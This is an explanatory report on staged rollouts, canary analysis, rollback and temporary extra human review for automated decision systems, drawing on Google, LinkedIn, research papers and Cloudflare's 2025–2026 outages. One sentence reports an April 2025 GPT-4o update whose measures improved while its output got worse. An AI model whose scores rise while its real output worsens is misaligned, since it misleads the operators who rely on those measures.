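# Staged rollout and temporary increases in human review when automated decision systems change

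## How a change to an automated decision system does harm, and two ways to limit it

An automated decision system is software that approves, refuses, scores or routes cases without a person deciding each one. Such systems block suspicious card payments, grant refunds, raise debts, merge code into finished products and permit or forbid the actions of other programs. Their operators change them often, and a mistake in one change repeats across the cases it affects until someone notices and reverses it. Two common safeguards are to release the change to a small share of cases first and to have people check more of the decisions for a while afterwards. Fairly simple arithmetic can show how much the second safeguard adds to the first.

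Legal definitions are often wider. A legislative text in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* also covers software that only facilitates a human decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes partial automation, such as a score that an officer sees before deciding. British data protection law is closer to the narrow sense. Its provisions on automated decisions apply to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* by the ICO, the British regulator. The narrow sense makes the counting easier because it leaves out cases in which a person decides and can overrule a bad score. Assisted decisions can still do harm. *When is a decision automated?* cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in 2021 even though the algorithm took no final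 decision.

### What counts as a change

A change is anything that alters the decisions. Most changes look nothing like a new system.

| Kind of change | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| New model | A bank replaces the model that scores card payments for fraud |
| New prompt (the written instructions to a language model) | A shop adds a sentence to the instructions of its refund chatbot |
| New threshold | A lender raises its minimum credit score from 600 to 620 |
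| New data file | An insurer loads this year's list of flood-prone postcodes |
| New policy text | A website rewrites the definition of harassment that its moderation model applies |
| New rule on which cases people see | A benefits office stops sending small claims to an officer |

Some changes affect how the model is run. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same release stages to a new model, new hardware, a new serving engine (the program that runs the model) and a new quantization scheme (a way of storing the model's numbers at lower precision). Other changes happen outside the operator's control. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists new versions from the model's provider and document collections that shift over time, and *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) describes behaviour that drifts with no intentional change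 to the code. An operator cannot stage the release of a change it doesn't know about, so only routine checking of decisions will find a fault caused by such a change.

The Government of Canada does not require older systems to comply with its directive after ordinary maintenance, security patches, or retraining that leaves the system working much as before. This is a reasonable rule for paperwork but a weaker one for safety, because an operator often learns only after release whether retraining changed the decisions. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google releases software, attributes most of the company's incidents to pushes of new programs or configuration.

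Deployment is the moment a change starts to affect real cases. A pilot of any size counts as deployment if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, and the Government of Canada applies its directive on that basis.

### From shadow run to rollback

A careful team first tests a change on stored cases, then does a shadow run, in which the new version processes real cases but nobody acts on its decisions. Microsoft's *Perform safe rollout of new deployments for real-time inference* describes the usual order for a new model on its cloud service. The team installs the new version with no traffic, copies 10% of live requests to it while clients still receive the old version's answers, lets it answer 10% of requests, then all of them, and finally deletes the old version.

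A shadow run exposes disagreements between the two versions at no risk to anyone. It cannot show how people would respond to the new version's decisions, because they never receive them. Google warns that when the two versions share stored data, the copied traffic can distort the measurements of both.

The next stage is the canary, a small share of real cases that the new version handles while the old one handles the rest. This is the first stage at which a wrong decision can hurt somebody. For changes to prompts, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a canary of 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. Teams need not pick the cases at random. *Towards enterprise-ready AI deployments* (Muthusamy, Slominski and Ishakian, 2019) proposes using a new model only where its confidence is high, leaving the other cases to the older model or a case worker, and lowering the confidence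 threshold as results come in. The early canary would then presumably contain mostly easy cases, and good results on those predict little about the hard ones.

In a staged rollout, the release widens in steps, and each step depends on the results of the last rather than on a fixed schedule. LinkedIn uses steps of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50% (Xu, Duan and Huang, *SQR*, 2018). Amazon Web Services (AWS) moves traffic in batches of 5–50%, with a wait between batches called a baking period (AWS, *Use rolling deployments*). If an alarm goes off during the wait, all traffic returns to the old version. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) computes the size of each step from the results so far, under a limit on risk.

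Rollback returns all cases to the earlier version. The Australian Government's *Statement 36* asks agencies to automate rollback for critical failures defined in advance and leave other failures to human judgement. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) notes that a model depends on the definitions and transformations of its input data, so a team that restores the old model may have to restore those as well. If no earlier version is fit to use, AWS's *Continuous deployment* suggests replacing the model with a simple, dependable rule as a fallback.

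### How much people check, and when

Review intensity is the share of automated decisions that people check. A temporary review increase raises review intensity for a limited time after a deployment, and its exit rule is the date or result that ends the increase. Factory inspectors follow written rules of this kind. Reviewers also miss some wrong decisions. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions shown to reviewers that they recognise as wrong.

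The timing of human review matters as much as its intensity. Reviewing a decision before it takes effect delays the case, but the reviewer can correct a mistake before it affects the person concerned. Reviewing it afterwards avoids the delay but leaves a wrong decision in force until the review. Later review mainly protects people whose cases come next, by revealing that something is wrong with the system.

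Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, mathematically analyze the review of automated decisions before they take effect. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score falls below a moving threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest. The system learns of an error only if the expert reviews that case, so without spot checks nobody would find errors made with high confidence. The method keeps the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target. The permitted gap includes a term equal to one divided by the product of the spot-check rate and the number of errors so far, so a 1% spot-check rate requires ten times as many errors as a 10% rate to make that term equally small. The analysis assumes that the expert catches every error in the cases reviewed.

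The choice of cases for human review can matter more than their number. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of decisions that scored highest on a measure of bias identified 55% of the harmed candidates, while reviewing a random 5% identified 6%. But that measure is designed to detect one known kind of harm. A change to the system may cause a kind of fault nobody foresaw, and in that case a random sample is safer, though less efficient.

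### The harm formula

The damage from a faulty change is a product of four factors:

wrong decisions = cases per day × share exposed × added error rate × days until the fault is found and reversed

Engineers use a similar calculation to rank the risks to a service. In *Know thy enemy*, an article for Google's cloud customers, Brown adds the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplies the total by the frequency of such failures and the percentage of users they affect. Separating detection from repair is useful here too, because different safeguards shorten each.

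The canary cuts the share of people exposed, and a staged rollout keeps that share low until the results justify more. Review after the decision shortens the time to find a fault, and rollback shortens the time between finding it and reversing it. Shadow runs and offline tests lower the added error rate by stopping some bad changes before they affect anyone. Review before the decision takes effect reduces the rate of errors that reach people and also helps find the fault.

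If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a change adds 1 percentage point to its error rate, a full release produces 100 additional wrong decisions a day. A canary release that applies the change to 5% of decisions affects 500 a day and produces 5 additional wrong ones. Over a week, the totals are 700 and 35 if the fault lasts the whole week under both releases.

That proviso is where the trouble lies. Suppose that people review n of the canary's cases in a day, that they recognise every wrong decision they see, and that errors strike cases independently. Each reviewed decision is sound with probability 0.99, so all n are sound with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The chance of seeing at least one error is the remainder:

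chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

| Canary cases reviewed in a day | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer with a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

The right-hand column uses 0.005 instead of 0.01 in the formula. Reviewing 300 of the canary's 500 cases is a review intensity of 60%, far above what most operators would pay for in normal operation. Shrinking the canary to 1% makes detection harder because it then holds only 100 cases a day, and a perfect reviewer who reads all of them still has a 37% chance of finding nothing.

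A small canary limits the harm but also gives reviewers fewer errors from which to find the fault. How far these effects cancel out depends on which decisions the reviewers check. Suppose a faulty change would make 100 of each day's 10,000 decisions wrong if fully released, and staff can check 100 decisions a day. If they spread their checks evenly over all cases, they see one decision in a hundred, so on average 100 wrong decisions go through by the time they find the first. A full release produces those 100 errors in a day and a 5% canary takes twenty days, so the canary delays the harm before discovery without reducing it. It does reduce the harm during the repair, when each further day adds 5 wrong decisions instead of 100. If staff instead spend all 100 checks on the canary, they see one in five of its decisions and find the first error after about 5 wrong ones. This reduces the harm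 before discovery twentyfold with the same staff hours, which neither the canary nor the review could do alone.

### Complications

If the old version also made mistakes, one wrong decision by the new version is little evidence that the new version is worse. A reviewer who finds three errors in 100 canary cases needs to know whether the old version would have made two or three, and finding out takes many more cases than finding a first error. Averages across the whole system hide the difference between versions. In Google's worked example, a version that fails 20% of requests and serves 5% of traffic adds only one percentage point to the overall failure rate. That increase may look like noise until engineers measure the two versions separately, a comparison Google has automated.

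A small rollout can lose more money than a larger one because faults take longer to detect. Xu and colleagues explain that at LinkedIn, a new feature that lowers revenue by 1% goes undetected at 10% of traffic even after two weeks, while two days are enough at 50%. The company also loses less at 50%, since two days at half exposure equal one full day of the fault and two weeks at a tenth equal 1.4 days. They also replayed 484 past experiments through an algorithm that decides whether each could expand to more traffic. It stopped 29% of them, including 9% at the 1% step and another 13% only at the 25% step. Part of that pattern follows from their definition of risk, which grows with the share exposed, so it isn't a pure measure of what small canaries miss.

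The outcome that shows whether a decision was right can also arrive late. A lender learns only after months whether a borrower repays, and may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, build this delay into a system that retrains models as conditions shift and puts each new model through a two-stage canary. Accuracy comparisons stop at the latest case with a known outcome, so the canary's accuracy can't be measured during the delay. A human reviewer can sometimes judge whether a decision was right the same day, which is a stronger reason for review after deployment than general caution.

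Their results also count against the canary. When retraining was weighted the same as one wrong prediction, removing both the canary and rollback improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. A likely reason is that an outdated model keeps handling most cases while the canary runs, so a cautious rollout can prolong the old model's errors.

Finally, restoring the old version affects only later decisions. It does not recover a payment, unsend a letter or bring back a deleted file. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recounts that in February 2017 a fault in login credentials caused 32,000 of the company's home routers to reset themselves to factory settings. Google took about 12 hours to recover fully, but restoring a login service does not by itself restore the settings on a wiped router. The harm formula counts all wrong decisions equally,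 whether or not they can be reversed. Xu and colleagues allow for something similar in their measure of risk by setting a minimum for the share of users exposed, so that a severe effect blocks a release even when it reaches very few users.

An operator can prevent harm from decisions of this kind only before they take effect. It could hold all 500 of the canary's daily cases for human approval, but a reviewer who catches half of all errors would still let through two or three of the five wrong decisions each day.

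## Google's canary analysis: comparing a partial release with the old version

Google's reliability engineers built their release method around comparing a canary, or partial release, with the old version. By 2018, a shared program at Google evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day this way. The engineers designed the method for failures that a computer can recognise, such as crashes and slow responses. Much of it also suits systems whose failures are wrong decisions, but most of the measurements don't.

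### Groups, size and measures

The part of a service that stays on the old version is the control. Google advises running the canary and the control at the same time. A team that replaces the whole service and compares the results with the previous day's can't separate the effect of the change from the effect of the date. After a Monday release, for example, it would compare a working day with a Sunday.

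The canary and control groups should be alike. A few overloaded machines can make a small canary look bad, and enlarging the canary reduces this effect. The groups should also be separate, which is harder because they often share databases and networks. A faulty canary that slows a shared database slows the control too, so the difference between them may stay small. The engineers therefore also check both groups against fixed targets. The canary can also affect the control through users, because its reply to one request may alter the same user's next request, which the control then handles. In a benefits system, the new version might refuse an applicant who applies again the next day and reaches the old version. Assigning each person, rather than each application, to one version would avoid this.

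The right size and duration for a canary depend on how varied the requests are. If they are similar, a short canary with little traffic is enough. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at night will miss them. A team that releases 20 times a day can't give each change a day-long canary without running several at once, which Google strongly advises against. For slow jobs such as video encoding, the canary has to last at least as long as one job.

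Google recommends ranking possible measures by how well they reflect problems that users notice, and keeping a dozen at most. On a website, failed requests and response times rank high, while processor use ranks low because it can rise without harming anyone and so cause false alarms. Repeated false alarms lead operators to ignore the canary or switch it off. Each measurement must also cover a period no longer than the canary, because an hourly error count taken during a 30-minute canary includes errors from before it began. In a staged rollout, operators check the small first step for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and can use subtler measures in the larger steps.

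The decision can be automatic. If the canary's error rate is too far from the control's, the release tool pauses the release and rolls it back, or alerts an engineer. If the rates are similar, the release continues.

In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests, but a canary that sends it only 5% of traffic keeps the overall failure rate to 1%. The engineers count these failures against an error budget, the amount of failure that a service's reliability target allows. If the target is 99.9% successful requests over 30 days of steady traffic, a full release of the faulty version uses up the budget in 3.6 hours, and the canary uses it up in 72 hours. Google assumes equally fast detection and rollback in both cases, which is reasonable for server errors because software counts them automatically.

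A very small canary can run permanently. If a service normally exceeds its target by 0.05 percentage points, a canary with 0.05% of the traffic could fail every request without pushing the service below the target.

### The Canary Analysis Service

*Canary Analysis Service* (2018), by Davidovič and Beyer, describes the program they developed to make these comparisons across Google. A release tool first installs the change on part of a service, then sends the Canary Analysis Service a description of the canary and control groups and the period to compare. The analysis service fetches measurements for both groups, runs its checks and returns a verdict, but never alters the running system. The release tool acts on the verdict.

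Each check uses a statistical rule to compare a series of measurements from the canary with a matching series from the control. One check might require that the canary's crash rate is not significantly higher than the control's, and another that both groups load a similar amount of data into memory. If any check fails, the release fails. In practice, the service needs at least five minutes of data.

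Engineers don't have to write the tests. By default, the service detects features of the program, such as its programming language and the types of request that receive the most traffic, and chooses tests to match. It may run dozens of tests with different tolerances. It then compares each result with those from earlier releases of the same program and ignores a failure if that test usually fails. When there is no useful history, it uses its most lenient setting.

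This reliance on history can lead the service to pass bad releases and fail good ones. Each retry adds to the record, so an engineer who keeps retrying a bad release can eventually make its fault count as normal. Davidovič and Beyer give the example of a good release that takes twice as long per request but does a much better job. The service would flag it in every region the release reached.

The verdict is PASS, FAIL or NONE. NONE means the service could not reach a verdict because the underlying infrastructure was unavailable. The developers deliberately left out a confidence score because each release tool would have needed its own rule for turning the score into a decision to continue, roll back or alert someone. They wanted that rule in one place, and they worried about producing artificial scores from meaningless heuristics. Without a score, a narrow pass looks the same as a clear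 one, and an operator deciding how many decisions people should check after a release would want to know the difference.

The evidence that the service prevented harm is encouraging but weak. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that it prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report noticeably more outage investigations among groups that didn't use it. But they worked on the system they were assessing, and those groups may have differed in other ways. They also say its effect is very hard to measure. They considered deliberately ignoring some FAIL verdicts to see what happened, but expected no clear answer because so many factors determine how bad an outage becomes. In some incidents, engineers disregarded a FAIL and released a broken version.

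### When the output is a decision

By 2022, teams were releasing machine learning models in a similar way. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran such models in fields including banking, advertising and autonomous vehicles. At many organisations, particularly large ones, a model that passed offline tests received 1% of traffic, then went through another check before it received more. Some engineers said that the gains from a new idea usually shrank at later stages, and one said that a full staged release could take several months. Six replaced faulty models with a simpler, older or retrained version. The researchers recruited engineers through professional networks and open calls, so the study shows that the practice existed but not how common or effective it was.

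Checks on crashes and response times don't detect a wrong approval, because the program still answers promptly and without an error. Comparing approval rates can also miss mistakes, since a version that wrongly approves 100 more applicants and wrongly refuses 100 more leaves the rate unchanged. Appeals are more directly related to whether decisions were right, but they arrive late and come mostly from people who were refused. Some measures even improve while the output gets worse, as happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025.

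Rare, serious errors are also difficult to detect with canary analysis. Davidovič and Beyer report that their service's relative comparisons work extremely poorly when a measure is normally zero. The number of disastrous decisions an automated system makes, such as deleting a customer's database, is zero on most days.

Human reviewers can supply the missing measure, but they have to review cases from both the control and the canary. Even if they never make a mistake, they need to review about 3,800 cases in each group to tell a 3% error rate from a 2% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

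Running the old version in shadow on the canary's cases requires much less human review, because people check only the cases where the two versions disagree. Where they agree, the change did not affect the decision, whether or not the decision was right. If the versions disagree on 4% of 500 daily cases, reviewers have 20 to judge. This method finds only errors that the change introduces or removes, so routine checks are still needed to find mistakes that both versions make.

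Sadeghian and colleagues use the same principle to decide whether a retrained model should replace the old one. They take the cases that exactly one of the models got right and calculate:

z = (new model's wins − old model's wins) / √(total wins)

The new model needs a z-score of at least 1 to pass. With 64 cases where only one of the models was right, the new model passes if it was right on 36 and the old model on 28. This standard is lenient because a new model that is no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

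### Late outcomes and shifting cases

Google's rule that a canary should run for longer than one job takes is hard to follow for loans that take years to repay. The system that Sadeghian and colleagues built checks for corrupted input data immediately and delays only the accuracy comparisons until outcomes arrive. It rolls back if too few outcomes arrive before a time limit.

If the new model gives every case the same answer during the wait while the old model's answers vary, the new model has probably broken. Disagreement between the models alone does not justify a rollback, because if the pattern in the data has reversed, a correct new model will disagree with the outdated one on nearly every case.

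Splitting cases at random helps when the cases are changing, because both versions receive the same mix. But the comparison covers only the canary period, and the version that does better then may not be better a month later. Both versions may be getting worse, so Sadeghian and colleagues also require the new model to do at least as well as always guessing the most common answer.

They tested the approach on 13 data streams. Eight were real, including records of electricity, weather and flights, and the other five were real streams to which they had added shifts or corrupted data. Outcomes arrived 800 cases late. The system retrained its model only after three conditions held:

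- a detector had signalled a shift in the data;
- at least 70% of the outcomes in the training period had arrived;
- the old model's accuracy had fallen by a set amount.

The new model then handled 20% of cases until 300 of them had known outcomes. If it passed, it handled every case until another 600 outcomes were known, while the old model ran in shadow. The researchers compared this system with six alternatives, including never retraining, retraining on a fixed schedule, and retraining after every detected shift with an immediate full release. The main experiment had 2,340 runs, each scored by the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

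The cautious system did not do best in every case, although the researchers had expected it to. When one retraining counted as one wrong prediction, scheduled retraining or immediate release had the best average score, or tied for it, on every stream. The cautious system did better when each retraining counted as many wrong predictions. On four streams, it beat scheduled retraining, immediate release and no retraining over a clear range of these values. On one of those streams, the range was 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining.

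The canary itself seems to have been part of the problem. Removing both the canary and rollback had helped on most streams. Adding a canary to the policy of immediate release lowered the score on 11 of the 13 streams and raised it on one. On a stream of forest data, the canary led to about 57 rollbacks per run, and the score fell by nearly 5% because many of the rejected models would have been improvements. The canary also did not reliably reduce the largest drop in accuracy, which was smaller with it on only 6 of the 13 streams.

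The canary's length explains some of this. Its two stages, including the wait for outcomes, took 3,700 cases. On one stream the pattern reversed every 2,253 cases, so the data had changed again before a canary could finish. On that stream, the cautious system scored worse than never retraining in 25 of 30 runs. Adjusting the canary's size is not a general remedy, since cutting its first stage from 20% to 10% of cases raised the score by 12,384 on one stream but lowered it by 2,945 on another.

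These results are a serious argument against putting every routine retraining through a slow canary when the data are shifting. They matter less to a shop that rewrites its refund policy while the old version still works well, because delay then does little harm. The experiment also counted all errors equally, so preventing a rare, very damaging mistake counted no more than preventing a minor one. The canary was simulated on stored data. The researchers had planned to measure directly whether a canary reduces the harm from each bad model, but they stopped that test because 167 of the 5,850 new models appeared too near the end of a stream to score, so the question remains open.

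### Setting each step from a risk budget

Google leaves the size of each step largely to judgement and past experience. *Balancing Risk and Reward*, by Li, Mao and Bojinov, gives an algorithm that calculates it. The team first chooses a budget, which is the largest total loss it will accept from the release, and a small probability δ of exceeding it:

P(total loss ≥ budget) ≤ δ

For each person who receives the new version, the loss is the outcome they would have had under the old version minus the outcome they had. The total loss is the sum of these differences. Nobody can observe what these people's outcomes would have been under the old version, so the algorithm estimates them from the control group.

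The algorithm then divides the permitted risk among the stages. With δ at 5% and ten equal stages, each stage may carry a risk of about 0.5%. For each version, the algorithm keeps an estimate of the average outcome and of the uncertainty around it, starting from the team's prior belief. After each stage it updates the average:

new estimate = (prior mean / prior variance + sum of outcomes / outcome variance) ÷ (1 / prior variance + number of users / outcome variance)

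The prior belief counts less as the number of users grows. The algorithm uses the updated estimates to predict the total loss for any size of next step. It chooses the largest step, up to half of all users, that keeps the risk of exceeding the budget within that stage's allowance. If no size qualifies, nobody receives the new version in that stage.

The table applies the formulas to settings from the paper's simulations, with 500 users per stage, a budget of 500 units and almost no prior knowledge. The calculations assume that the 5% risk is split evenly over ten stages and that the observed averages equal the true ones.

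| Stage | Users given a version that gains 1 unit per user | Users given a version that loses 1 unit per user | Total loss so far from the harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 250 | about 140 | about 150 |
| 3 | 250 | about 140 | about 290 |
| 4 | 250 | about 35 | about 325 |

Both versions start with 13 users because the algorithm has almost no information about either. The good version reaches the maximum at the next stage. The harmful version reaches more than a quarter of users before its release slows as it uses up the budget, and by then the results already point to harm. The algorithm keeps the loss within the agreed amount, but it has no rule to stop at the first good evidence of harm, so a team that wants one has to add it.

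In tests of 5,000 simulated releases, the loss exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, against the 5% allowed. This held for four patterns of outcomes, including yes-or-no results and results with extreme values. The researchers also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn. For privacy reasons, they had only group averages and spreads, so they simulated the individual users. When part of the budget was held back for later stages, the algorithm's schedule roughly matched the one LinkedIn's staff had chosen by hand. This suggests that the algorithm produces realistic schedules, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would have prevented any harm.

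The algorithm failed when the new version's effect got worse at every stage. It sizes each step from earlier results, so it kept underestimating the next loss and exceeded the budget more often than allowed. A decision system could have the same problem if its cases change over time, and if outcomes arrive late, the algorithm would have few results to update from.

An operator could define the budget as a number of wrong decisions and have human reviewers count them. If reviewers recognised only half of the wrong decisions in each group, the measured loss would be about half the true loss, and a budget of 500 wrong decisions would allow about 1,000.

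## Cloudflare's bot scores in November 2025: a change that reached every server at once

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of servers that sit between websites and their visitors, passing on requests and filtering out attacks. By 2025 it released its software in stages with automatic rollback, much as Google does. But on 18 November 2025 most of its core traffic stopped flowing because it had sent out a small data file for its bot detection without going through those stages.

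### The score and the feature file

Bots are programs that visit websites automatically, and Cloudflare scores every request by how likely it is to come from one. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, part of its customer documentation, a score of 1 means a program almost certainly sent the request, and 99 means a person almost certainly did. Cloudflare's *Bot signals* labels scores from 2 to 29 "likely automated" and scores from 30 to 99 "likely human". Zero means the system computed no score.

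Customers write rules that use the score to allow a request, block it, or present a challenge, which is a test meant to stop programs but not people. A sample rule in an older copy of Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* blocks every request that scores below 30 unless it comes from a known good bot. No person reviews individual visitors. In early 2024, Cloudflare's network handled more than 55 million requests a second.

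The score comes partly from a machine learning model, which judges each request by traits called features. In November 2025, the model used about 60 features, which a configuration file listed. Software rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. In its account of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) explained that bot operators change tactics quickly and that frequent updates to the file let the model react to new kinds of bot.

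Cloudflare released new versions of the model more carefully than the feature file. By 2022 it ran each new version in shadow mode first, according to its *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots*. Means's *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* describes a gradual release in which engineers compared the new version with the previous one at every step, separately for different kinds of traffic. The feature file could also change the scores, but Cloudflare treated it as configuration, meaning a program's settings rather than the program itself. The company's system for distributing settings reaches 90% of servers within seconds, according to *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published that December.

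### What happened on 18 November

The trouble started when engineers were changing a database's permissions so that each query would run under the account of the user who made it, which would stop one user's bad query from affecting others. As a side effect, users could now see descriptions of the underlying tables as well as the combined tables they normally worked with. The program that built the feature file retrieved a list of columns by table name, without specifying the database. That list had always contained each column once, but now it contained duplicates, which the program wrote into the file.

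On each server, the bot module reserved memory for at most 200 features, more than three times the number in use. The new file exceeded that limit, and the code that read it couldn't handle the error. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't fit its other figures, since twice 60 is only 120.)

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the change to database permissions |
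| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' websites |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two dependent services switch to a workaround, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the bot file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file goes out to all servers and core traffic largely recovers |
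| 17:06 | All services work normally again |

According to the account's timeline, core traffic was disrupted for three hours. Software detected the problem within three minutes, but finding the cause took about two more hours, and restoring an old file took most of another hour. The account's main text gives 11:20 as the time of the first failures, and the December plan gives a shorter outage of about two hours and ten minutes.

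*Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, found that some customers began redirecting visitors to their own servers rather than wait for a fix. This started at around 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. These websites lost Cloudflare's bot protection and often became slower. When the social network X switched, the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds.

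The fault had two effects because Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles each request. On the new proxy, requests that depended on the bot module failed and visitors saw an error page. The old proxy kept working but gave every request a score of zero. Customers on the old proxy who didn't use bot scores in their rules noticed nothing, but those who blocked scores below 30 turned real visitors away. A later copy of Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* recommends a rule that blocks only a score of 1, which would have let in all real visitors and all bots.

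The old proxy's failure was smaller but harder to detect. A count of server errors would have missed it, but anyone who looked at the bot scores would have seen only zeros, which point to the bot system. More human review could hardly have sped up detection, which took no more than three minutes, but checking the decisions themselves might have shortened the two-hour search for the cause.

### How a staged change lost its stages

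Engineers were updating the database cluster (the group of machines that hold the database) one part at a time. Every five minutes, a query ran somewhere on the cluster to produce the feature file. The file was bad if the query ran on an updated part and good otherwise, but either way it went to every server.

Suppose a tenth of the cluster has the update. In an ordinary canary, the fault would affect a tenth of requests continuously. Here, it affects all requests about a tenth of the time. The average exposure is the same, but there is no control group because all servers receive the same file. Engineers can only compare one five-minute period with the next, and Google advises against this kind of before-and-after comparison.

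ThousandEyes, which was monitoring from outside the network, saw services repeatedly fail and recover. A test might pass at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and pass again at 11:45. Internal faults rarely behave like that, so Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack like the recent series of very large ones that flooded networks with traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down at about the same time. This was a coincidence, but it led some of the team to think that somebody was attacking both. The fluctuation ended only when the whole cluster had the update, because every new file was then bad.

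The November change lacked the gradual rollout that had helped engineers catch an earlier fault in the same product. Means recounts that an update a few years before had caused the bot detection to flag real visitors. Cloudflare monitors the model by comparing its scores with traffic whose origin it already knows from other evidence. Accuracy fell on home internet connections, where most visitors are people, in one group of data centres after another, in the order in which a software release was reaching them. From this pattern, the engineers worked out that the release was to blame, and they reversed it before it reached most data centres.

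A staged rollout helps with diagnosis as well as limiting harm, but only if the change also reaches individual cases in stages. In November, the database change was staged, but the file generated from the database went to every server at once. A team that changes something upstream has to ask what the changed part produces, and release that in steps too. This is easier to see in hindsight, because the permission change was a security improvement to a database and presumably nobody thought of it as a change to bot detection.

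Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December, before it had finished the repairs. Cloudflare (2025) reported that engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly published software vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they switched the tool off through the global configuration system, which carried that second change to every server within seconds. The second change triggered a bug in the old proxy that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

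### The repairs

By May 2026 Cloudflare had extended its method for releasing software to configuration. The team responsible for a service defines the steps of a release and the measurements that indicate success or failure, and the release system then continues, pauses or reverses the release automatically. In *Scaling with safety*, Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% limit on the share of requests that return a server error over ten minutes. They also replay data from past incidents to see how quickly the system would have reacted.

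The new part is a program called Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package, releases the package in steps while monitoring the network, and rolls it back automatically if something goes wrong. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* report of May 2026, teams could release settings this way before Snapstone, but doing so took each team a lot of work, and many settings weren't released this way. Snapstone can handle any unit of configuration that a team defines, including a data file like November's or a switch like December's.

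If a server can't read a new file, it also now keeps using the last one that worked. If it has no such file, it lets traffic through without the bot module. Cloudflare says that November's fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That seems plausible, but Cloudflare doesn't report having tested its prediction by rerunning the faulty file.

If Cloudflare lets traffic through when scoring fails, it still has to supply a score for customers' rules. A fallback score of zero would block all traffic for customers who block everything below 30, as happened on the old proxy, while a score of 30 or more would let every bot past those rules until the repair. Cloudflare's December plan suggested allowing requests through with "a passable classification", which would let the bots in. Using the last good file avoids this choice, though its features would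 be slightly outdated.

As another repair, Cloudflare has split its Workers runtime, which runs customers' own programs, into independent copies for different groups of customers. Each change goes to customers on the free plan first, and the least critical groups get updates sooner and more often than the most critical ones. A change that breaks the service should therefore affect only a small share of free customers before the system automatically rolls it back. In one seven-day period in spring 2026, this system started more than 50 deployment runs, or at least one every three and a half hours on average. That pace leaves little time for a period of extra human review after each run.

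Releasing a change to free customers first is a sensible way to catch crashes but a poor way to catch wrong bot scores. Free customers are not a random sample, and Cloudflare shows its automatic breakdown of bot traffic only to customers on paid plans. Presumably few free customers block visitors by score, so if the bot file were also released to them first, a version that scored people as bots could pass that step without turning many people away. Engineers would have to examine the scores directly. Cloudflare describes the division by customer group as a feature of the Workers runtime and says it is extending the pattern to other systems.

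Human review comes in earlier, when engineers write code. Cloudflare now has mandatory engineering rules, and an AI system checks all code against them. Code that it flags for a possible violation needs additional manual review. One rule forbids the programming shortcut that let the oversized file cause a crash, and another requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in the expected state. Reviewers do no extra work on code that isn't flagged, but violations that the AI system misses get no extra review, and Cloudflare doesn't say how often that happens. The review also covers code and not decisions, so it wouldn't catch a readable file that makes the bot scores worse.

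The repair programme caused an outage of its own. In February 2026 Cloudflare automated the manual task of removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to announce. A bug made the program retrieve the list of all addresses instead of only those awaiting deletion. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that it withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total, in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) noted the irony that a system meant to improve reliability had contributed to the failure. The program worked through its list gradually, which gave people time to notice the problem before most customers were affected. But this was not a staged rollout, because the program had no rule for stopping based on the results of earlier deletions.

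### Is the speed worth it?

The case for releasing changes immediately is stronger in bot detection than almost anywhere else. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, a Cloudflare post from August 2026, Pope argues that attackers adapt in days while a conventional model waits months for its next version. He adds that attackers learn to beat a defence that stays the same by sending test requests, seeing which ones get through, and adjusting. On this view, a delay both holds back the new protection and gives attackers more time to study the old one. Cloudflare now retrains its model continuously instead of shipping fixed versions.

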